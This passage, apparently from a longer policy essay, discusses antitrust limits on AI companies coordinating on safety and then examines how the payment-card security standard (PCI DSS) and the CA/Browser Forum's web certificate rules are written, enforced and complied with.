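Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, safety talks between companies. He said it would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The two positions are compatible for much of what consortia do, because sharing vulnerabilities and drafting specifications do not need a waiver, though a binding pause probably does. A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect an agreement that came out of them.

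The Trump administration has been hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about any safety collaboration before judging it (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

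Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the campaign a ruse and argue for structured safety talks in the meantime. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests.

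Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One objected that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers' own incentives had proved inadequate. The Chamber published selected anonymous answers without saying how many people had replied, so the answers show the range of expert arguments better than they show how common each one is.

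The respondents disagreed about how far current law can accommodate joint safety work. Some thought courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing lost competition against safety, and that agencies that accepted safety as an excuse would soon hear many other social excuses. This respondent's reading of the case is the better one when applied to a pause. The disagreement matters less for an ordinary specification, since giving buyers better information benefits competition.

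Several respondents recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A consortium could describe its planned information exchange or audit scheme and receive an answer before starting it. But such a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. The department can also change its position later.

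The government already has a stronger tool in section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies for national defence, and companies that act within the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials oversee the process, which protects the public better than a waiver for private talks would, but companies cannot use the section unless the government agrees to sponsor them. Brokers have similar protection for some of their joint rules because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them. The private authority that the three AI companies plan would start without a supervisor.

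Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for an AI law and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Both approaches are legally much safer than an agreement between companies, since antitrust law protects lobbying and the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies does not apply to a company acting alone.

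### The European rules

The European Union's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101 of its main treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

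The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more specific about standards than the American statutes. Under the guidelines, a standardisation agreement will normally not restrict competition if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Coalition for Secure AI would come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A members-only group would have to justify itself in other ways, for example by showing that its standard faces competition from other standards.

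In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, an AI standard carries less legal risk if it sets a minimum that companies may exceed than if they agree not to exceed it.

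Europe's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, which suggests little sympathy for a joint slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver, which is nearly right. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this guidance does not bind national courts, so a European subscriber could still sue.

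## Payment cards and a security standard enforced by contract

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard write security rules together but enforce them separately, which carries less antitrust risk than a joint boycott. Their Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business, large or small, that stores, processes or transmits card data. A business that breaks the rules can be fined, be charged for fraud losses or lose the ability to take cards. The card industry has used these penalties for about 20 years, and no AI consortium has similar ones.

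### Why the networks merged their rules

In the early 2000s each big network ran its own security programme, so a shop that took several brands of card had to satisfy several overlapping sets of rules for the same tills and servers. Visa released the first common standard under its own brand in December 2004, and the other networks aligned their programmes with it, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). (Verizon, a telecoms company, also sells security assessments.)

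In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which they own and govern equally. Finextra's *PCI security standards council established* reports that the companies said they wanted a system more accessible and efficient for merchants and payment processors. Equal ownership also meant that Mastercard did not have to enforce a document that a competitor could rewrite.

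The card networks gave up little by cooperating. They shared a problem, because a thief who breaks into a shop's payment system can take every brand's card numbers at once. Their rules also mostly bind other companies, and merchants and processors pay for most of the precautions, whereas each firm in the two-firm example paid for its own. The networks therefore had less reason than AI developers do to keep the standard weak, and more reason to ask for precautions that cost more than they are worth.

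### One requirement and its test

Version 3.2.1 of the standard, which applied until March 2024, had 12 key requirements, such as restricting access to card data. These contained 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures for assessors to follow.

Key requirement 6 was to develop and maintain secure systems. Under requirement 6.2, firms had to install their suppliers' security patches, with critical ones installed within one month. For test 6.2.b, the assessor had to select a sample of systems and compare the patches on each with the supplier's list. The test was precise enough for two assessors examining the same computer to agree.

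They may not look at the same computer, though. Suppose a retailer has 500 servers and 25 of them lack a critical patch. An assessor who checks 20 at random has about a 35 per cent chance of picking only patched ones, and would then pass the retailer even though it breaks the rule.

A firm with a legitimate reason for not meeting a requirement can use a "compensating control" instead. For example, if an old till cannot run the latest patch, the shop might isolate it on a separate network. About a quarter of the firms in Verizon's 2023 data used at least one such control.

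### How a fine reaches a shop

The council does not fine anyone. Enforcement passes through a chain of contracts:

1. The council writes the standard and approves the assessors.
2. Each network makes the standard part of its own compliance programme. It holds **acquirers**, the banks that handle merchants' card payments, responsible for their merchants.
3. The acquirer writes the duty into its contract with the merchant, usually with a clause that makes the merchant repay any fine the network imposes.
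4. The merchant shows each year that it complies. Businesses with more than a million card transactions a year need an assessment by an approved outsider, according to Data Protection Report (2016). Smaller ones mostly fill in a questionnaire about themselves.
5. If the merchant falls short, the network can fine the acquirer, which collects the money from the merchant. After a breach the merchant may also owe the cost of fraud and replacement cards. In the worst case it loses its contract and can no longer take cards.

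In 2010, for example, thieves broke into the payment network of the American retailer Genesco. Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers about $13 million, and they passed the charge on to Genesco. Genesco denied that it had broken the rules and sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back.

Losing card payments, the heaviest penalty, could close a small shop, much as exclusion by web browsers can close a company that issues website certificates. The threat is less believable against a supermarket chain, because the network and the acquirer would lose the fees on its card sales. The penalty is therefore hardest to use against the firms that hold the most card data.

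Acquirers also have mixed motives, because the networks rely on them to report which merchants comply but can fine them for those that do not. The trade magazine Digital Transactions describes a survey of 25 acquirers that served 1.14 million merchants, about 15 per cent of the American total. The survey put compliance at 67 per cent among the largest class of merchants, which differed from Visa's figure. Branden Williams, the consultant who oversaw the survey, attributed much of the difference to what acquirers tell Visa, and said an acquirer "may choose to report a merchant as compliant when it may not be".

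The government has occasionally made compliance with the private standard a legal obligation for a company. When the FTC settled a case against the hotel group Wyndham over data breaches, its order required the company to follow PCI DSS and undergo independent audits every year, according to Francis.

### Who pays the assessor

The merchant chooses the assessor and pays the fee. An assessor who fails a client may lose next year's work to a more lenient competitor, and many assessors also sell the client other security services. The main check on these incentives is the council's power to withdraw an assessor's approval.

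The FTC (2016) responded to the conflict by ordering nine assessment companies, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and part of Verizon, to explain how they worked. It asked whether clients had a say in an assessment's scope and the drafting of the report, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2016). Scope matters because a merchant that persuades its assessor to leave out a neglected server can pass without fixing it.

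*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six commercial scanning services on a purpose-built shopping website, to which the researchers could add any of 35 security flaws covered by the standard. None fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and services certified sites that still had major flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

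The experiment is strong evidence that certification was lax, because the researchers knew exactly which flaws the scanners should have found. It cannot show whether the scanning services wanted to please clients or just had poor software, but a service that gets paid whether or not it finds the flaws has little reason to improve its software.

### How many firms stay compliant

Nearly all merchants have formally adopted the standard, because they accept it when they sign up to take cards, but far fewer comply with it. Verizon's reports measure compliance at interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before the formal annual review. Nearly all the firms in its recent data had passed an earlier review, so the figures mainly show how many had kept their controls in place since then.

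| Year of check | Firms meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| **2012** | 7.5% |
| **2013** | 11.1% |
| **2014** | 20.0% |
| **2015** | 37.1% or 48.4% |
| **2016** | 55.4% |
| **2017** | 52.2% |
| **2018** | 36.7% |
| **2019** | 27.9% |
| **2020** | 43.4% |
| **2021** | 38.9% |
| **2022** | 32.4% |
| **2023** | 14.3% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015). Of the two figures for 2015, the first comes from Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016) and the second from the 2024 edition. The difference between them suggests that the series is not fully consistent. The early data covered Verizon's own clients, while the latest data came from six assessment companies.

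The samples are also small. The 2023 percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 firms, nine of them fully compliant, and the 2022 percentages with a sample of 34. Even if the 63 firms were chosen at random, the true share of fully compliant firms could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 per cent. Verizon does not claim that its data represent all firms, and it attributes part of the fall in 2023 to preparation for a new version of the standard.

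Full compliance is a strict measure because a firm fails it with a single lapse. A firm with a 99.5 per cent chance of meeting each of 252 requirements, independently of the others, has only a 28 per cent chance of meeting them all. In 2023 the average firm was missing just 4.5 per cent of its controls.

Some of the missing controls were important, however. Nearly 39 per cent of the 2023 checks found a failure to meet the requirement for regular vulnerability scans, and about a quarter found a failure in the patching test. In the 2015 report, only 28.6 per cent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. A yearly certificate is therefore poor evidence of a firm's security in any particular month, and evidence of AI conformity has the same problem.

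### Certified firms that were breached

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American merchants, passed its assessment in April 2008. That year, thieves used malicious software on its network to steal data from roughly 130 million cards. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors that March and restored it within about two months. Heartland kept processing Visa payments in the meantime, and later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

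The retailer Target obtained its certificate in September 2013. About two months later, thieves entered its network with a login they had stolen from a heating contractor, then installed software on its tills that copied some 40 million card numbers.

The council held that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so any breached company could not have been compliant. Vijayan (2015) remarked that this sounds circular but appeared to have some empirical support, because Verizon had found no breached firm that was fully compliant when it was breached.

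The reply may well be true of Heartland and Target, since a firm can pass its assessment and later let a control lapse. But if investigators reclassify every breached firm as non-compliant, no breach can count against the standard. The reply also supports only the claim that the controls work when all of them are in place. Merchants, banks and customers rely on a different claim, that a certified firm is reasonably safe, and both breaches are evidence against that claim.

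Verizon's finding is weaker support than it looks. Its figures for 2015 are consistent with a sample of only 16 breaches. If one merchant in 20 were fully compliant on a given day, and compliance gave no protection, there would still be a 44 per cent chance that none of the 16 was compliant. The longer record, in which Verizon found no compliant firm among those whose breaches it investigated over 11 years, is harder to attribute to chance. But the investigators' job was to look for failures, and the standard has hundreds of requirements, any of which a firm could fail.

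### Comparisons of compliant and non-compliant firms

Several comparisons suggest that compliance helps, though none is conclusive. The blogger Dissent (2010), in *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study*, summarised Verizon's first report, which found that breached organisations were 50 per cent less likely to be compliant. In its 2016 report, Verizon compared breached firms with a control group of firms at their interim checks and found that average compliance was 42 percentage points lower in the breached group. The largest gap, 86 points, was in logging and monitoring access to card data. Breaches at firms with poor logs often go unnoticed for months.

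The two groups also differed in other ways. Most of the breached firms had never validated their compliance, while the control group was paying for assessments, so its members probably took security more seriously in general. The standard may have made them safer, or firms that were already careful may have been more likely to comply.

Verizon also found that only about 9 per cent of firms with a confirmed card breach between 2010 and 2015 had validated their compliance beforehand. The significance of this figure depends on how common validation was among all similar firms. If 30 per cent of them had validated, validated firms were breached at about a quarter of the rate of the others, but if only 9 per cent had, the two groups were breached at the same rate.

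In a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 64 per cent of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, against 38 per cent of non-compliant ones, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The survey covered 670 security practitioners, most of whom nonetheless doubted that the standard improved security (Global Security Mag's *New Study Finds PCI DSS Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*). Respondents reported their own compliance status, so a firm that learned it was non-compliant only after a breach would have made the standard look more effective. Imperva, which sells security products, sponsored the survey.

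A fairer test would be to record each firm's certificate and latest check results before anyone knew which firms would be breached, then count the breaches over the next few years. The acquirers and networks hold much of the necessary data and could let independent researchers use it without naming the merchants.

### Who should pay for card security

Retailers have long complained that the networks made them pay for the cards' poor security. The National Retail Federation, an American trade association, told Congress in 2009 that merchants had to keep card numbers to settle disputed payments and then took the blame when thieves stole them. It wanted the networks to make the cards harder to misuse. In 2016 it asked the FTC to investigate the council on antitrust grounds.

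The networks argue that merchants are best placed to protect the data because they control the systems that thieves steal it from, and that card-issuing banks already bear much of the cost of fraud. Visa also said in 2010 that its rules did not require merchants to store full card numbers, although some acquirers had made them do so.

Both sides have a point, since merchants alone can patch their own servers and only the networks can redesign the card. Chips are one such redesign, and are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. From October 2015 the main networks made American merchants without chip terminals liable for certain kinds of fraud at their tills. Mastercard reported that counterfeit fraud costs fell 54 per cent in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chips. Retailers also had to pay for the terminals, which cost $500 to $1,000 each by a 2014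 estimate. Chips do not protect online payments, and in Canada fraud in online, telephone and mail orders grew by more than other card fraud fell.

Encrypting the card number inside the terminal gives more protection, because a thief on the shop's network then gets nothing usable. It also leaves an assessor fewer systems to check. A merchant that can afford this encryption may gain more from having no readable card data than from guarding that data well.

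### Version 4 and the 2025 deadline

The council released version 4 in March 2022, with 64 new requirements according to Verizon Business (2023). The old version expired two years later, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet the new requirements that the council had postponed. The document grew from 139 pages to 360, mainly because of added guidance. A minor revision, 4.0.1, has since replaced version 4. The software company SAP (2026) had one of its payment products assessed against it in March 2026.

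One change addresses thieves who tamper with scripts, the small programs that run on a website's payment page. In 2018 attackers used this method to copy card details from about 380,000 British Airways transactions as customers typed them in. Version 4 requires merchants to keep a list of these scripts, authorise each one and watch for tampering. These requirements became mandatory almost seven years after the attack, even though the council needed no government's approval.

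Version 4 also lets a firm meet the objective of many requirements with controls it designs itself. This suits new technology better than a fixed list does, but the assessor now has to judge whether an unfamiliar control is good enough. The firm still pays the assessor.

It is unclear whether the new version has improved security. Verizon's compliance figures end in 2023, when firms were still following the old version. Thefts have continued since the deadline. In November 2026, the online fashion retailer Revolve notified at least 200,000 people that thieves had taken their personal and card information, according to PYMNTS's *Revolve Reports Breach of Fashion Retail Platform* (2026).

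## Web certificates and a security standard enforced by browsers

A shop that breaks the card rules faces penalties passed down through a chain of contracts. Browser makers can enforce a security standard more directly, because their software can warn users away from any website whose security certificate they do not trust. The companies that issue these certificates compete with one another, but they and the browser makers vote on a common set of rules. Almost every certificate is public, so researchers can measure compliance much better than for payment cards.

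### One careless authority endangers every site

When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser uses a key supplied by the site to set up an encrypted connection. The encryption doesn't protect the customer if the key came from an impostor. A **web certificate** is a digitally signed statement that a key belongs to a specific domain name, such as example.com. An organisation called a **certificate authority** signs the certificate, but must first check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a certain file on the website.

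Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, point out that an authority can lie or make mistakes too, so the browser needs a way to decide which authorities to trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a **root store**, a list of authorities their software accepts. An authority must pass audits to get onto the list.

Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so an attacker only has to find the most careless authority, as *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) explains. A bank can buy its certificate from an excellent authority and still lose its customers' passwords because a different authority gave a thief a certificate in the bank's name. Kumar, Wang and colleagues found in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* that 64 companies owned the authorities in their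 data in July 2017. If each company had an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be 47 per cent.

The best-known break-in happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that every major browser trusted. The attackers issued more than 500 rogue certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the email of about 300,000 people in Iran, according to Dechonet's *What Happens When a Root CA Gets Compromised*. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and it soon went bankrupt.

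### Two groups, each with a veto

Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum is not a company or an association and, according to its *Bylaws v2.5*, has no regulatory power over its members. It published its first standard, for a premium type of certificate, in 2007. In 2011, the year of the DigiNotar breach, it adopted the Baseline Requirements, which cover all publicly trusted web certificates. They specify how an authority must check applicants, what a certificate must contain, how long it may last and how quickly the authority must revoke (cancel) a faulty one.

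A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and 50 per cent plus one of those cast by browser makers, not counting abstentions. Each group can therefore block a change the other wants, and the browser makers cannot present a rule as a joint standard without the authorities' support.

### The votes on certificate lifetimes

The members have argued for years about how long a certificate may last. If a company sells its domain name, it may still hold a working certificate for a website that now belongs to someone else. The certificate can be revoked, but browsers' checks for revoked certificates are slow and unreliable, whereas an expiry date always works.

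Long certificate lifetimes also prolong the effects of mistakes. In 2019, an authority could issue a certificate valid for 825 days based on a check of the applicant that was already up to 825 days old. A faulty check could therefore affect a website for four and a half years.

Shorter lifetimes create more work for website owners, who are the authorities' customers. The Baseline Requirements initially allowed 60 months and later 39. Further cuts went to a vote:

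| Vote | Proposed maximum | Authorities | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2017** | 13 months | 1 for, 24 against, 3 abstained | 2 for, 2 against | Failed |
| **March 2017** | 825 days | At least two-thirds for | A majority for | Passed |
| **September 2019** | 398 days | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstained | 7 for, 0 against | Failed |
| **April 2025** | 47 days by 2029 | 25 for, 0 against, 5 abstained | 4 for, 0 against | Passed |

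Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, was the only authority to support the proposal in the first vote, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Microsoft voted against it because it thought 13 months was too short to be workable, according to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot*. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records that the members compromised on 825 days three weeks later.

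In 2019, Google proposed limiting certificates to 398 days. The certificate authority Entrust opposed the limit because its supporters had provided no comprehensive security analysis (Bailey, *Ballot SC22*, 2019). When another authority, DigiCert, polled its customers, 81 per cent of those who responded opposed the limit, and 70 per cent did not automate the replacement of certificates. Sleevi replied for Google that these answers showed how dysfunctional many companies' handling of certificates was (*Ballot SC22*, 2019). This may explain the customers' objections, but it does not supply the missing security analysis. The proposal needed 21 of the 31 votes that authorities cast for or against it, and it got 11 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

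Apple then imposed the limit alone. In February 2020 it announced that its Safari browser would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). Google followed, and Cooper noted that the two companies' browsers accounted for more than 80 per cent of browser use. Few website owners would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone, so the authorities that had won the vote still had to comply.

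Apple could also do more than reject individual certificates. Santoni (2020) wrote to Apple in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* that authorities understood it would treat longer-lived certificates as a violation of its root store policy, and asked it to say so publicly. An authority that violates the policy risks losing Apple's trust altogether.

In 2025 Apple proposed to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in stages, with the support of Google, Mozilla and the authority Sectigo. No authority voted against it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The first cut, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. Authorities that keep issuing certificates for a domain will eventually have to recheck who controls it every 10 days.

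Six authorities that had opposed the 398-day limit in 2019 voted for the 47-day limit in 2025: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Entrust and two other former opponents abstained. The other 11 did not vote in 2025, at least under the same names, so the vote was unanimous partly because the voters had changed.

Apple's action in 2020 probably helped to change the others' minds. Until then, voting against shorter lifetimes had preserved the longer ones. Once a browser maker could impose its limit despite losing the vote, the authorities had more to gain by negotiating the timetable. Apple gave them about six months' notice in 2020, whereas the 2025 vote gave them almost four years to prepare for the final reduction.

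Another possible explanation is that several authorities sell software that automates renewal, and shorter certificate lifetimes increase demand for it. A company with 1,000 certificates has to renew about 920 a year if each lasts 398 days, and nearly 7,800 if each lasts 47. At 20 minutes per renewal, the work grows from about 300 hours a year to 2,600, so almost any such company will want to automate it. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum*, which announced the result, also advertised the company's automated products.

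The Taiwanese authority TWCA abstained because it thought the last cut, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic and nobody could show how much risk it would remove. It also worried that some websites would stop using encryption, according to Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. Entrust had similarly complained about the lack of evidence six years earlier. The 2025 proposal gave many reasons for shorter lifetimes but did not estimate how many attacks they would prevent.

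### Public logs and public confessions

Browser makers can punish an authority only if someone notices its mistakes. In 2013 Google started Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which operators can add certificates but from which they cannot remove any. It works as follows:

1. The authority sends a new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
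3. The browser looks for these promises when a user visits the website. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that do not have them, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

An authority that keeps a certificate out of the logs therefore makes it useless in those browsers. But the logs reveal a bad certificate only after the authority has issued it, and only if somebody checks them. In September 2025 it emerged that the Croatian authority Fina had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a popular service. Cloudflare's own alerts had missed them, and an outside researcher found them, according to Zeltser.

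Some rules are also hard to check from the logs. A domain owner can publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue its certificates, and the Baseline Requirements require every authority to consult the list. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) found that the design of these lists prevents proper auditing.

Anyone who finds a problem can report it on a public website run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The authority must then publish an incident report, according to Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*. These reports name the authority, whereas SAFE's lessons would leave out the names of the AI companies involved. Authorities publish the reports despite the embarrassment because browser makers can remove those that refuse to explain themselves.

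Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* analyses 1,690 of these incidents from 2014 to 2025. Browser makers and other root store operators discovered 52 per cent, and outside software tools detected another 14 per cent. The authorities discovered only 9 per cent, despite having full access to their own records. A scheme that relied on authorities to find and report their own failures would have missed most of these incidents.

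### How Symantec and Entrust lost browsers' trust

The heaviest penalty for an authority is removal from a root store. Removal can end the authority's business, but it also harms websites that did nothing wrong. If Chrome suddenly rejected all of a large authority's certificates, millions of sites would show security warnings, and some users would blame Chrome. Browser makers have therefore removed large authorities gradually.

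Symantec and its subsidiary brands had issued about 5.2 million of the 61 million valid certificates that Kumar and colleagues examined in July 2017. That year Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in Symantec's certificates after a long series of problems. In particular, Symantec had let outside partners approve certificates without proper supervision, according to SSLMate's history of failures by certificate authorities. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

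In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, and Mozilla followed for Firefox. Both cited several years of compliance failures. In one case, Entrust was slow to revoke more than 26,000 faulty certificates, according to daily.dev's *WebPKI and You*. Chrome's cut-off took effect in November 2024. Certificates that Entrust had issued earlier kept working until they expired, which gave its customers time to find another supplier. Early in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

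Shorter certificate lifetimes will make this penalty easier to use. When Chrome rejected only new Entrust certificates, existing ones could remain valid for up to another 398 days. If a browser made a similar decision from 2029 onward, the existing certificates would expire within 47 days.

Unmitigated Risk counts 16 cases in which an authority lost browsers' trust, 10 of which followed a documented pattern of earlier incidents. The median time from an authority's first incident to its removal was 3.2 years. That delay gives the authority fair warning, but it also leaves the public relying for years on a company with a record of failures.

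### Faulty certificates from 2012 to 2017

In a study published in 2018, Kumar and colleagues turned the Baseline Requirements and a related technical standard into 220 automatic checks in a program called ZLint. They ran it on about 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, taken from the logs and from scans of the internet. ZLint applied each rule only to certificates issued after the rule took effect.

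| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2012** | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| **2013** | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| **2014** | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| **2015** | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| **2016** | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| **2017** | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Old mistakes lasted longer than these rates suggest. Of the 61 million certificates still valid in July 2017, about 140,000 had errors. This is 0.23 per cent, ten times the rate for certificates issued that year. (The study's table gives 0.02 per cent for this group too, which must be a slip.)

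Small authorities made errors much more often than large ones. Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel had issued 80 per cent of the valid certificates and made almost no errors, with Let's Encrypt making 13 in 37 million certificates. But 48 per cent of the issuing organisations made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates, and most of those organisations had issued fewer than 1,000. There can therefore be many bad authorities even when the average error rate is low, and an attacker can exploit any of them.

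Automatic checks can be wrong too. A correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* removed D-TRUST and several other authorities from the paper's lists of the worst offenders because bugs in the checking software had produced false errors.

ZLint mainly finds formatting errors, such as a domain name in the wrong field. It cannot detect whether the certificate authority checked who controlled the domain. A certificate for a bank's website could pass all 220 checks even if it was issued to a thief, so the fall in errors is strong evidence of better compliance but only indirect evidence of less harm.

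Errors of form may still indicate deeper problems. Among the 16 organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were much more likely to have lost browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71). However, all the organisations that lost trust belonged to two companies, so this is a small sample.

### Rules, software or Let's Encrypt?

According to the counts in the table, the number of faulty certificates fell by 88 per cent between 2012 and 2015, while the total number of certificates tripled. Neither Let's Encrypt nor the popular checking programs can explain this part of the fall, because Let's Encrypt opened to the public only in December 2015 and the first of the programs came out in early 2016.

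The Baseline Requirements are a plausible cause because they took effect in 2012, but there was no comparable group of authorities not subject to them. A single company could also have a large effect. GoDaddy left a required field out of roughly 37,000 certificates that were still valid in 2017, and presumably many more that had expired. It fixed the problem in 2013.

The growth of large automated issuers such as Let's Encrypt explains most of the fall in the error rate from 2015 to 2017. The number of faulty certificates fell by only a third in that period, while the total grew almost fifteenfold, mostly because of these issuers. If authorities had made the same number of errors in 2017 but issued only 2.3 million certificates, as in 2012, the error rate would have been 1 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. The fall before 2015 must have had other causes, and the written rules are a leading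 candidate.

Programmers could write ZLint because the Baseline Requirements were specific enough to turn into code. Since 15 March 2025, the requirements have obliged every authority to run checks like ZLint's when it issues certificates, according to SecurityWeek.

Newer measurements cover different samples, so they do not extend the table. In *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 34.8 million certificates that contain international text, such as domain names in Chinese or Arabic. They found errors in 0.72 per cent, partly because they added 50 checks that ZLint lacked. They also found a large improvement since 2015, which they attributed to research, public logs and checking software.

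The kinds of failure have also changed. According to Unmitigated Risk, governance failures, such as breaking a published policy or missing a disclosure deadline, rose from 21 per cent of incidents in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* (Wilson, 2026), an AI-assisted review of 141 incident reports for Mozilla, found that manual slips had become less prominent and that more problems came from automated systems that did not fully implement the rules. In several cases, checking software was running but did not cover the rule that the authority broke.

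Recent rules address the weakness that ZLint cannot detect. Authorities must now check a domain from several places on the internet, which makes it harder for an attacker to fool them by diverting traffic near one location. The members have also voted to phase out 11 older ways of checking who controls a domain, including some that rely on post, phone calls or email, according to Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*.

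### Do browser makers have too much power?

The system depends heavily on a few companies. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logging systems, objects that only the browser makers can act when the logs expose a bad authority. Chrome has 78 per cent of the browser market, according to Unmitigated Risk. An authority removed from Chrome's list of trusted authorities can complain to Google, but it has no equivalent of a broker's right to appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

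Google also competes with the authorities it judges. Its certificate business issued 13.5 per cent of new certificates in the four weeks to 19 June 2026, second to Let's Encrypt, which issued 54.5 per cent, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). Google can also add rules without winning a vote. In 2025, for example, Chrome's policy required authorities to stop issuing web certificates that could also identify the visitor to a site. The Greek authority HARICA added the rule to its own policy but later issued certificates that broke it, as it reported in *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS*.

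The main reply is that browser makers have good reason to protect the public. Grindal and colleagues argue that these companies need people to trust the web, and that one bad certificate can hurt the users of every browser. Certificate authorities earn their money from website owners, who want certificates to be cheap and convenient, while the people whose passwords are at risk pay them nothing. Like the card networks, each browser maker enforces the rules on its own, which limits its antitrust risk.

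This reply is convincing when browser makers remove an authority after years of documented failures. It is weaker for rules such as the 47-day limit, because browser makers do little of the extra work and the website owners who do most of it have no vote.

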